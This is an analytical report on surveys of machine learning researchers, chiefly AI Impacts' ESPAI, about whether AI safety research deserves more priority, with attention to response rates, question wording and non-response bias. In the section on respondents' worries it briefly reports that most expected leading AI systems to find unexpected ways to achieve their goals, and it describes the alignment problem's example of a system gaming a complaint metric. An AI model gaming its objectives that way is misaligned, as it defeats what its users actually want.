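# What surveys of machine learning researchers show about support for prioritizing AI safety

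## How the AI Impacts surveys were run and what they asked

In October 2023, 70% of the AI researchers who answered the question said that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does, up from 49% in 2016. Both figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI safety research here means research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable.

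AI Impacts describes its work as answering "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence", and in most of ESPAI, respondents make forecasts. They estimate when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do every human job, and whether the long-run results will be good or bad for humanity. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) addresses those forecasts. The question about safety research is a small part of the survey, and respondents answer it by judging what society should do instead of making a forecast, so doubts about how well AI researchers predict the future bear on it only indirectly.

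Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four rounds. She and her colleague John Salvatier worked on the first with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Grace answers common criticisms of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote it before the 2024 results appeared, so comparisons over time use the first three rounds.

### Whom AI Impacts invited

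AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain leading peer-reviewed conferences and journals in the previous year, rather than picking experts by reputation. Conferences matter most in machine learning because most of the field's research appears there.

The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two of them: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS in 2016) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 AI Impacts added four more:

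- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence
- AAAI, short for the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence
- JMLR, the Journal of Machine Learning Research

Grace notes that researchers widely regard NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top conferences in machine learning and JMLR as its top journal. AAAI and IJCAI rank slightly lower and cover a wider range of AI topics.

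Publication is a transparent test of expertise that leaves the organisers little room to choose people whose views they like. However, it counts a doctoral student with one paper the same as a professor or an engineer at a company, and it excludes a senior researcher who published elsewhere that year.

### The 2023 round, step by step

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The team collected about 21,800 authors' names from papers published in 2022 at the six venues, then found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%) in those papers and other sources.

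According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team tested before the main mailing whether payment would increase the response rate. It put the addresses in random order and offered the first 1,003 people $50 and the next 1,003 nothing. Both groups received invitations on October 11. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. Depending on their country, respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.

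The remaining 90% of the list received invitations on October 15 and reminders on October 17, 20, 22 and 23. The survey closed on October 24. The team estimated that it took a median of about 16 minutes, so the $50 payment may have appealed more to students than to well-paid engineers.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would be less likely to opt in or out because of them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients could still guess that the survey would ask about risk, either because they remembered a previous round or because they followed up the links to earlier rounds and the team members' names and affiliations in the emails.

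Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 working ones. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses, counting anyone who answered at least one question. The response rate was 15% of the people successfully contacted. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work reported in the journal article. Grace has responded to the suspicion that AI Impacts might shade its results to please its funders by saying that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, and that much of what she raises goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. The team also registered its 2023 analysis plan publicly in advance and released the full questions and anonymized answers, which are stronger safeguards than this argument about incentives.

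### The earlier rounds and their response rates

The 2016 survey went to authors from the 2015 conferences. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports 352 responses from 1,634 authors (21%). For the 2022 survey, the team contacted a random half of the authors from the 2021 conferences because it was sharing the pool of addresses with another survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 people contacted (17%).

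| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML (random half of authors) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answered the question on prioritizing safety research | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

The 2022 round also lost more people along the way: 73% of respondents finished it, against 95% in 2023.

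Grace and colleagues compare these response rates with an analysis of 199 surveys that Michael Hamilton published in 2003. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but larger surveys had lower rates, with around 10% expected for those sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace also cites a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), similar in size and recruitment, which had a 4% response rate. A rate of 15% is respectable by those standards, but roughly six in seven of the people contacted did not take part, and the results could still be affected by non-response bias, the error that arises when people who do not answer hold different views from those who do.

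### Why 1,329 people answered and not 2,778

Half the respondents have no answer in the last row of the table because they were never shown the question. To cover many topics in 15 minutes, the survey software sent each respondent down a random path through the questions, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. People who saw a question nearly always answered it. In 2023, the average response rate per question was 96%, excluding demographic, free-response and follow-up questions.

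Respondents were shown questions at random, so the 1,329 people are a fair sample of all 2,778. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. This effect was small in 2023, but the 2016 figure is based on 167 people.

### The safety-priority question

The question (the "safety-priority question" from here on) begins by defining AI safety research as any AI-related research whose primary aim is to minimize the potential risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving what the systems can do. A parenthesis adds that this covers only risk reduction beyond what better capabilities would bring anyway. For instance, a more accurate vision system makes a driverless car less likely to hit someone, but research aimed mainly at improving the system's accuracy would not qualify.

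The version that AI Impacts used in 2022 then lists four examples of AI safety research. One is work on making machine learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, provided the purpose is safety and robustness. Another is research on long-term existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. The other two are formal verification for AI, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, and policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI.

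Respondents then say how much society should prioritize this research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They choose among five answers: "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" and "much more". The 70% in the headline is the combined share who chose "more" or "much more", and "support" below always means that share. There is no "don't know" option, so someone with no idea how much safety research goes on could skip the question or, probably more often, choose the middle answer.

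AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means and how they reach an answer. In 2023 it also ran a small experiment on this question, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the journal article. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to see either the old list of four examples or the same list with a fifth, which was developing methods to identify, measure and mitigate biases in AI models so that their decisions are fair and ethical. One might have expected the longer list to attract more support, because many researchers who have no interest in existential risk care about bias.

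The new wording made no detectable difference. The team compared the two groups' average answers with a Welch t-test, which does not assume equal spread in both groups, and found t(1327) = -0.58, p = 0.564. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 56% of the time. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations. With about 660 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from -0.14 to +0.08 standard deviations, which excludes all but a small effect. The team therefore pooled the two groups, and the new wording did not impair comparison with earlier years.

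The experiment tested the effect of adding one example to an already varied list. AI Impacts did not try a version without existential risk, or one with no examples, so the result does not indicate which kind of research respondents had in mind.

### What an answer of "more" can mean

The definition is so broad that researchers with very different concerns could all answer "much more." One might think advanced AI could end the human race. Another might consider that science fiction but want more interpretability research so that doctors can inspect the software that reads their patients' scans. A third might care chiefly about policy. The example about maximizing public benefits fits awkwardly under a definition built on minimizing risks, and even someone thoroughly optimistic about AI could support it. A majority for "more" therefore does not establish majority support for any particular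 research programme, and the 70% is not the share of researchers who fear catastrophe.

The question's relative form is a less obvious but probably more serious problem. Respondents say whether they want more or less safety research than they believe exists, but AI Impacts doesn't record either amount. A researcher who believes that 2% of AI research goes to safety and wants 5% would answer "more". Another who believes the figure is already 10% and wants 8% would answer "less", despite wanting more safety research than the first. The question gives no estimate of current effort, so respondents rely on their own guesses, which could differ widely in a field this large.

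Respondents also judge against the current amount of safety research, which changes between surveys. A researcher who answered "more" in 2016 and then saw safety research grow to the size he wanted should answer "about the same" in 2023, even though his view hasn't changed. Another might switch from "about the same" to "more" because capabilities have advanced quickly and the old level of effort no longer looks adequate. The question measures dissatisfaction with the present balance, not how much safety research people think there should be. "Much more" could mean 50% more or ten times as much.

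Giving AI safety more priority usually means giving something else less, such as research on capabilities, other public spending or researchers' own time, but respondents did not have to say what they would cut. "Society" is also vague, and could mean governments, companies, universities or all of them. A researcher could choose "much more" while assuming that someone else would do the work and that her own grants would stay the same.

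## How support changed between 2016 and 2023, and whether the rise is real

Support rose 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, then one more point by 2023. AI Impacts published the full 2016 breakdown with the 2022 answers, and published the 2023 answers later.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
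| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| **Support ("more" or "much more")** | **49%** | **69%** | **70%** |
| Number who answered | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Sampling error on support | ±7.6 points | ±5.6 points | ±2.5 points |

Almost all the growth was in the strongest answer. The share choosing "much more" rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022 and 34% in 2023, while the share choosing "more" hardly changed. "About the same" fell by 18 points between 2016 and 2022. Some researchers could have moved from "about the same" to "more" while a similar number moved from "more" to "much more", so these figures don't show that researchers jumped straight from the middle answer to the top one.

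The share of respondents who wanted less safety research fell from 13% in 2016 to 8% in 2023. Those who wanted more outnumbered them by about four to one in 2016 and about nine to one in 2023.

### Why published figures differ by a point or two

The 2016 figure is 49% in AI Impacts' comparisons, 48% in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and 47% in a later paper by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which cites the same survey. With 167 respondents, each person accounts for 0.6 percentage points. If 81 people wanted more safety research, support was 48.5%, which could be rounded up to 49% or truncated to 48%. A figure of 47% would mean 78 or 79 people. The figures therefore differ by two or three respondents, probably because of rounding or how each team treated incomplete answers.

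The share wanting less safety research also varies by source, from 13% in the table to 12% in the 2017 paper and 11% in the summary AI Impacts wrote when the first results came out. The 49% figure is the best to use because it matches the full breakdown and AI Impacts uses it in its own comparisons.

There is a similar discrepancy for 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported support of 69%, but the 2025 journal article by Grace and colleagues gives 68%. The lower figure may be the sum of the rounded shares, 35% for "more" and 33% for "much more". For example, if 93 of the 263 respondents chose "more" and 88 chose "much more", their shares would round to those figures, but together they would make up 68.8%.

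### Could chance explain the rise?

The last row of the table gives the usual 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in support and n is the number who answered. For 2023 that is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,329), or about 2.5 percentage points either way.

The margin of error on a change is wider than the margin on a single survey because both surveys contribute error. For the change from 2016 to 2022, it is about 9 points, so support probably rose by between 11 and 29 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise that large, but the size of the rise is quite uncertain because the 2016 sample was small.

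Support rose by one point from 2022 to 2023, but the margin of error on that change is about 6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7.

### A 2019 survey suggests the rise came early

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of machine learning researchers run between September 16 and October 13, 2019, in the middle of the six-year gap between the first two rounds of ESPAI. Zhang and another team member, Allan Dafoe, had worked on the 2016 survey, and the team recruited people in much the same way. They emailed 3,030 researchers, made up of people who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and a group who had taken part in the 2016 survey. Each respondent had a one-in-ten chance of winning a $250 gift card. 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

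Of these researchers, 68% wanted AI safety research to have more priority than it had at the time. AI Impacts found almost the same share three years later.

However, the two surveys defined safety research differently. After consulting AI safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues dropped ESPAI's restriction to work aimed mainly at reducing risk. They described the field as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. One of their examples was making systems handle adversarial inputs (data designed to fool them) or data unlike their training data, which many researchers would regard as ordinary good engineering. Their examples left out existential risk and policy research, both of which ESPAI mentions.

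The survey changed in other ways too. Respondents could answer "I don't know", and the question named the tech industry, academia and governments as examples of who might do the prioritizing. Just before this question, respondents rated their familiarity with safety research. 3% said they were not at all familiar and 15% said they were very familiar.

It is unclear how much these differences matter. A broader and less controversial definition probably attracts more support, but it also makes the existing amount of safety research look larger, which could persuade some people that the field already has enough. Zhang and colleagues caution that the different definitions may explain the increase since 2016, and AI Impacts warns that much of their data is not directly comparable with ESPAI. In 2023, AI Impacts ran an experiment that added an example about bias, but the result is only slightly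 reassuring because the definition itself stayed the same.

If the definitions are comparable, support rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2019 and then barely changed.

In ESPAI's figures alone, 20 of the 21 points of growth came before ChatGPT. AI Impacts stopped accepting answers to its 2022 survey on August 3, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The 2019 survey is needed only for the stronger claim that the rise was over by autumn 2019.

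None of these surveys tested what caused the change, but Zhang and colleagues describe a period when researchers heard a lot about the social effects of their work. Companies, governments and civil society groups published dozens of sets of AI ethics principles, and in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. These events could have made researchers more receptive to safety research, but many other events could have done so too.

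### Changed minds or new researchers?

The surveys compare different groups of people, and the field grew greatly between them. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2016. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the eligible group, which implies that the full group had about 8,500 people. At least four in five of those 8,500 were not contacted in 2016.

Support could therefore have risen without many researchers changing their minds, if newcomers held more favourable views. The overall figures of 49% and 69% don't show how much of the rise came from newcomers and how much from changed minds. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, so that it could compare the same researchers' answers over time. That comparison can help separate the two causes.

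### Why 69% to 70% need not mean that views stood still

There was some reason to expect the figure to change in 2023. Grace and colleagues note that in the year before the survey, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, two public letters on AI safety drew many signatures, and governments in the US, UK and EU began to address AI regulation.

But respondents judge safety research against its current priority, which was probably rising too. If support stays constant while safety research grows, that implies researchers want more of it than before, since those satisfied with the growth would have switched to "about the same".

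The five answers also stop at "much more," which one in three respondents had already chosen in 2022. People like them could not choose a stronger answer in 2023, even if they had become more alarmed.

This argument depends on how much respondents thought the priority of safety research had grown, which ESPAI did not measure. Work on capabilities also boomed in 2023. A respondent who judged priority by safety's share of all AI research might have thought it had fallen, and could then answer "more" without wanting a larger share than before.

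Answers to another ESPAI question, which does not depend on a moving baseline, show no sign of growing alarm. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The flat support figure is compatible with researchers' views having strengthened, weakened or stayed the same.

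### How large would non-response bias have to be?

The margins above cover only chance, not non-response bias.

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and 70% of those respondents supported prioritizing AI safety. Nobody knows the views of the other 85%. For support among everyone contacted to fall to 50%, support among non-respondents would have to be (0.50 − 0.15 × 0.70) / 0.85, or about 46%, which is nearly 24 points below the respondents' figure. If 60% of non-respondents were supportive, overall support would still be about 62%.

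A plausible difference in response rates could produce a gap of 24 points. If exactly half the people contacted wanted more safety research, AI Impacts would still have found 70% support with response rates of 21% among those people and 9% among everyone else. The lower rate is 60% of the average. In 2023, people working in industry responded at a similar 61% of the average rate.

Researchers in industry may have been busier, or less interested in $50. A similar disparity could erase the majority only if willingness to respond depended just as strongly on opinions about safety research, which the invitation did not mention. That seems unlikely, though the response rate alone cannot rule it out.

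Non-response is a weaker explanation for the rise, because a constant bias would push the figure in the same direction in every survey. Suppose that true support was 49% in both 2016 and 2022 and that the 2016 sample was representative. To get 69% in 2022, AI Impacts would have needed responses from about 24% of supporters and 10% of everyone else. Supporters would have been as likely as others to respond in 2016 but more than twice as likely in 2022, even though AI Impacts recruited people in much the same way.

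If that happened, publicity is the most plausible cause. The 2016 survey attracted wide attention, so more people could have recognised its successor and guessed its questions.

### What AI Impacts checked

Grace looked for signs of this kind of recognition in 2022. According to AI Impacts' FAQ, she sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its concern about AI catastrophe. Response rates before reminders were similar across logos, at 8% to 9%, and the affiliations made no systematic difference. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more responses.

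People could also have quit after seeing the questions, but 95% of respondents reached the end in 2023, so this could not have biased the results much. Even if none of the 492 people who opened the survey without answering wanted more safety research, counting them would only reduce support from 70% to 59%.

Dropouts are a bigger concern for 2022, when 27% of respondents did not finish. But support would fall to the 2016 level only under the extreme assumption that all of these people left before reaching the safety-priority question and none of them wanted more safety research. Support would then be 0.73 × 69%, or 50%.

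Grace thinks that people who already work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, as many suspect, but that there are too few of them to change the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer that most safety researchers would presumably choose. Even if all of those respondents supported more safety research, removing them would leave support among the rest at about 67%.

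Some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands, and two gave reasons connected with the consequences they expected from this kind of research. One concern was that long-term risks get attention at the expense of systemic problems. Grace suggests that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If they did make up 10% and none of them wanted more safety research, while other non-respondents supported it at the same rate as respondents, overall support in 2023 would be 64%.

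Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides people in industry, the groups less likely to respond were women (66% of the average rate), authors with at least 1,000 citations (69%) and people in Asia (84%).

These differences would not change the result much unless they coincided with large differences of opinion. In 2019, 36% of the non-respondents Zhang and colleagues looked up worked in industry. If about a third of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 also worked in industry, industry researchers would make up only about a fifth of respondents. Even if support were 20 points lower in industry than elsewhere, correcting this imbalance would reduce overall support by less than 3 points.

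The earlier surveys similarly overrepresented junior researchers. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. In 2019, 33% of respondents were doctoral students, compared with 20% of non-respondents. Because this bias appears in every survey, it could distort the measured level of support but is unlikely to have caused the rise.

The 2023 survey added four publication venues, but this cannot explain the main increase either, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys both drew only on NeurIPS and ICML. The added venues could affect only the comparison between 2022 and 2023. Where Grace and colleagues checked, NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had very similar opinions to the full sample, but the preprint does not separately report their support for prioritizing AI safety.

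Several checks on whether the rise is real are limited because they don't measure support for prioritizing safety. When AI Impacts tested whether demographic differences were related to opinions, it used forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how good or bad its effects will be. For example, it reports that 59% of respondents with more than 1,000 citations put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, almost the same as the 58% among all respondents. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48%.

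Grace's strongest argument that the results are not biased also concerns extinction risk. Respondents who had given little thought to the social impacts of advanced AI gave the same median estimate of that risk, 5%, as the full sample. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the extinction result, but weaker evidence about the safety-priority question, because people can want more safety research for reasons unrelated to extinction. Other researchers could use the anonymized answers to repeat the test on that question.

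### The 2024 results

As of early December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results of the 2024 round. Grace described them as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the same words were still on the AI Impacts page in June 2026. The latest available figure for support is therefore from October 2023.

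## How strong the support is, judged by other questions and other surveys

The 70% who wanted more priority for safety research in 2023 did not have to rank it against other work in AI. Answers to other ESPAI questions show more clearly how strong the support was. Most respondents worried about what AI could do, but they were split on whether progress should slow down, and they did not generally think that the best-known safety problem deserved researchers' time ahead of other problems.

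### The alignment problem

AI Impacts asked respondents about the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want and not merely what they literally specified. For instance, a system told to reduce the number of complaints a hospital receives might do it by making complaints harder to file. The survey summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with highly capable systems "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It then asked how important the problem is, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on it today.

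In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Compared with other problems in AI, 36% thought it was harder and 21% much harder, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

People can hold all these views at once. Some may have expected the problem to matter only for much more advanced systems, and doubted that work done in 2023 would apply to those systems. Others may have thought the problem was too hard to make progress on.

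The answer about value also doesn't conflict with the 70%, because the two questions use different comparisons. A researcher who thinks alignment is just as valuable as computer vision, but that far fewer people work on it, would say both that alignment is no more valuable than other problems and that society should prioritize it more than it does now.

Alignment is also only one part of safety research as ESPAI defines it. If 70% of researchers wanted more safety research and 54% rated alignment very important or higher, at least 16% wanted more safety research without rating alignment that highly.

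### Faster or slower progress

AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that slowing down lets a rival get ahead.

Even so, only a minority of respondents, about 35%, preferred slower progress (30% "somewhat" slower and 5% "much" slower). Another 38% preferred faster progress (23% "somewhat" and 16% "much", which don't sum to 38% because of rounding), and 27% preferred the current speed, so the median respondent favored the speed of 2023.

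At least half of those who wanted more safety research therefore did not want AI to slow down. Because 70% and 38% add up to 108%, at least 8% of researchers must have wanted both more safety research and faster progress. These views are compatible, since someone who hopes AI will speed up the search for new medicines could see safety research as a way to get them sooner without a disaster.

Opinions on pace may have changed a lot since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it does not call for an immediate slowdown. The signers were self-selected, so their number does not indicate what share of researchers agree.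 Still, public support on this scale from inside the companies is a reason to treat the 2023 answers as dated.

### What respondents were worried about

About half the 2023 respondents (1,345 people) rated eleven possible scenarios by how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. These five drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
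|---|---|
| AI helps spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI helps manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

More than 30% of respondents were also this concerned about each of the other six scenarios. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers don't separate how bad a scenario would be from how likely it is. Someone might be very concerned about deepfakes because they are already common, and about engineered viruses because they could kill millions.

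In most of these scenarios, people use AI to do harm and the system does what its user wants. Solving the alignment problem would not stop a government from using an obedient system to monitor dissidents. But ESPAI's definition of safety research includes some policy work, so a researcher with these concerns still had reason to answer "more".

Respondents also saw technical problems that safety research might address. Only 20% of the 912 people who answered the question thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Interpretability research, which the safety-priority question lists as an example, might help with this. And 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

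However, when asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 44% of respondents said "to a large extent" and 11% said "almost entirely". Since 70% supported more safety research, at least a quarter of respondents must have supported it while believing that misunderstandings explain much of the concern about risk.

### A larger survey from University College London

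ESPAI covers people who published at a few leading venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a wider group. The team, at University College London (UCL), wrote to people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing to arXiv, a public preprint site, between January 2020 and February 2024. This group included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

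Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

This optimism is compatible with wanting more safety research. Most people who fly presumably think the benefits outweigh the risks, but few would want less research on air safety.

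Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. In one way this is a stronger commitment than answering "more" in ESPAI, because the burden would fall on the respondents' own profession rather than on "society". But it doesn't necessarily imply support for more research. A researcher could want companies to pay for the harm they cause and think that the prospect of paying would make them careful enough.

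In the UCL survey, four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it, according to the technology news outlet Tech Brew (2025). ESPAI respondents leaned slightly towards faster progress, but someone who wants somewhat faster progress could still oppose developing AI as quickly as possible.

### Why 3% and 70% can both be right

The result that attracted most attention came from an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. No category came close to a majority:

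| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| "Black box" systems | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Some answers under other labels might also reflect fears about very powerful AI. Adding answers labelled "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" to the alignment and existential risk categories brings the total to 12%, or less if some answers had more than one of these labels.

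Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". But respondents could choose only one answer, so the question can't show how many were also concerned about something they didn't choose.

For example, misinformation was the greatest worry of 9% of UCL respondents, while 86% of ESPAI respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The other 91% in the UCL survey may also have been concerned about misinformation. When UCL respondents chose from a list of possible harms, disinformation was in their top three, along with the use of data without consent and cybercrime.

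The same reasoning applies to existential risk. The median ESPAI respondent put a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Someone with that view could still worry most about job losses, because they seem almost certain or would come sooner. That person could also want more safety research because of either worry, or for some other reason.

The 3% therefore can't contradict the 70%. Only a question about whether there is already enough safety research could do that. Zhang and colleagues asked this in 2019, and 68% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority.

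If the people ESPAI surveys are broadly similar to the UCL respondents, extinction is probably not the biggest worry for most researchers who want more safety research.

Respondents' worries also varied with their expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The UCL team did not define the term. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and about 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not agree. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who did not.

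### The dispute over method

Each team has criticised the other's survey. AI Impacts posted Grace's criticism in October 2025, in response to an earlier report of the UCL results, and the UCL team's paper followed in March 2026.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. They say that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for the probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes similar objections to ESPAI's framing from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and from a participant who regretted taking part.

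This criticism of the extinction forecasts is reasonable, but it applies much less to the safety-priority question, which doesn't ask for a forecast. It also doesn't account for the eleven scenarios. According to AI Impacts, the half of respondents who rated those scenarios did so before the survey mentioned extinction.

Framing could still have had some effect on the 70% figure. Human extinction comes up on the third page of the survey, and people who have just thought about it might be more likely to support more safety research later. AI Impacts' experiment with the question's wording did not test for this. The best evidence against a large effect is that Zhang and colleagues found a similar figure, 68%, using a definition that left out existential risk.

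Grace's main complaint about the UCL survey is its response rate, which she gives as 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. The UCL team gives 7.6%. Both figures for the UCL survey are correct. The team invited 99,516 authors, and its figure is based on the 7,595 who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished, and Grace's figure is based on the 4,260 finished responses that the team analysed (4.3% of the people invited).

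Neither figure is directly comparable with ESPAI's 15%, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. It is fairer to compare the two surveys stage by stage:

| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Reached the end | about 2,640 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Responses used | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

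ESPAI's rate was two to three times as high at the first two stages. AI Impacts excludes failed addresses, while the UCL team divides by everyone on its mailing list. This makes little difference, since dividing by all 20,066 of AI Impacts' addresses would only lower its rate from 15% to 14%.

Payment probably explains part of the gap, since AI Impacts offered $50 and O'Donovan's team at UCL offered nothing. People who answer without payment are more likely to be interested in the subject already, and the UCL team accepts that there was probably some self-selection.

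Grace also says in AI Impacts' FAQ that the UCL team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey, and excluded 20% of completed surveys. The March 2026 paper largely resolves the complaint about transparency by giving the subject categories and dates and stating that the team picked the 99,516 names at random from 165,226 authors. The team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, so the 1,058 excluded surveys presumably lacked that consent.

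Grace's point about bias still stands, since the UCL paper describes nothing comparable to AI Impacts' precautions and checks.

ESPAI is therefore better for estimating what share of researchers at leading venues hold a given opinion, including that safety research should be prioritized more. The UCL survey is better for finding out which worries researchers raise unprompted.

### What AAAI members preferred

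The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs the AAAI conference, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. The survey drew 475 responses, about two thirds from academics and a fifth from people in companies (AAAI, 2025). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the project from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

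O'Donovan and colleagues note that 77% of these respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The other 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

The 77% result is weaker evidence of support for safety research than it may look. Few people would object to an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and many respondents may have thought the alternative, pursuing AGI, was unrealistic. In the same survey, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up the methods of the time would produce AGI. A researcher who thought AGI was a distraction could be among the 77% without wanting more safety research.

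### How well researchers know the subject

A smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), tested how familiar AI experts are with the ideas behind safety research. Of the 1,090 people contacted, 111 (10%) responded. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, but the list also included around 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

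Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before reading a short passage about AI. Among them, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. Even if all of them agreed with the statement about catastrophic risks, about 75% of the other participants did too.

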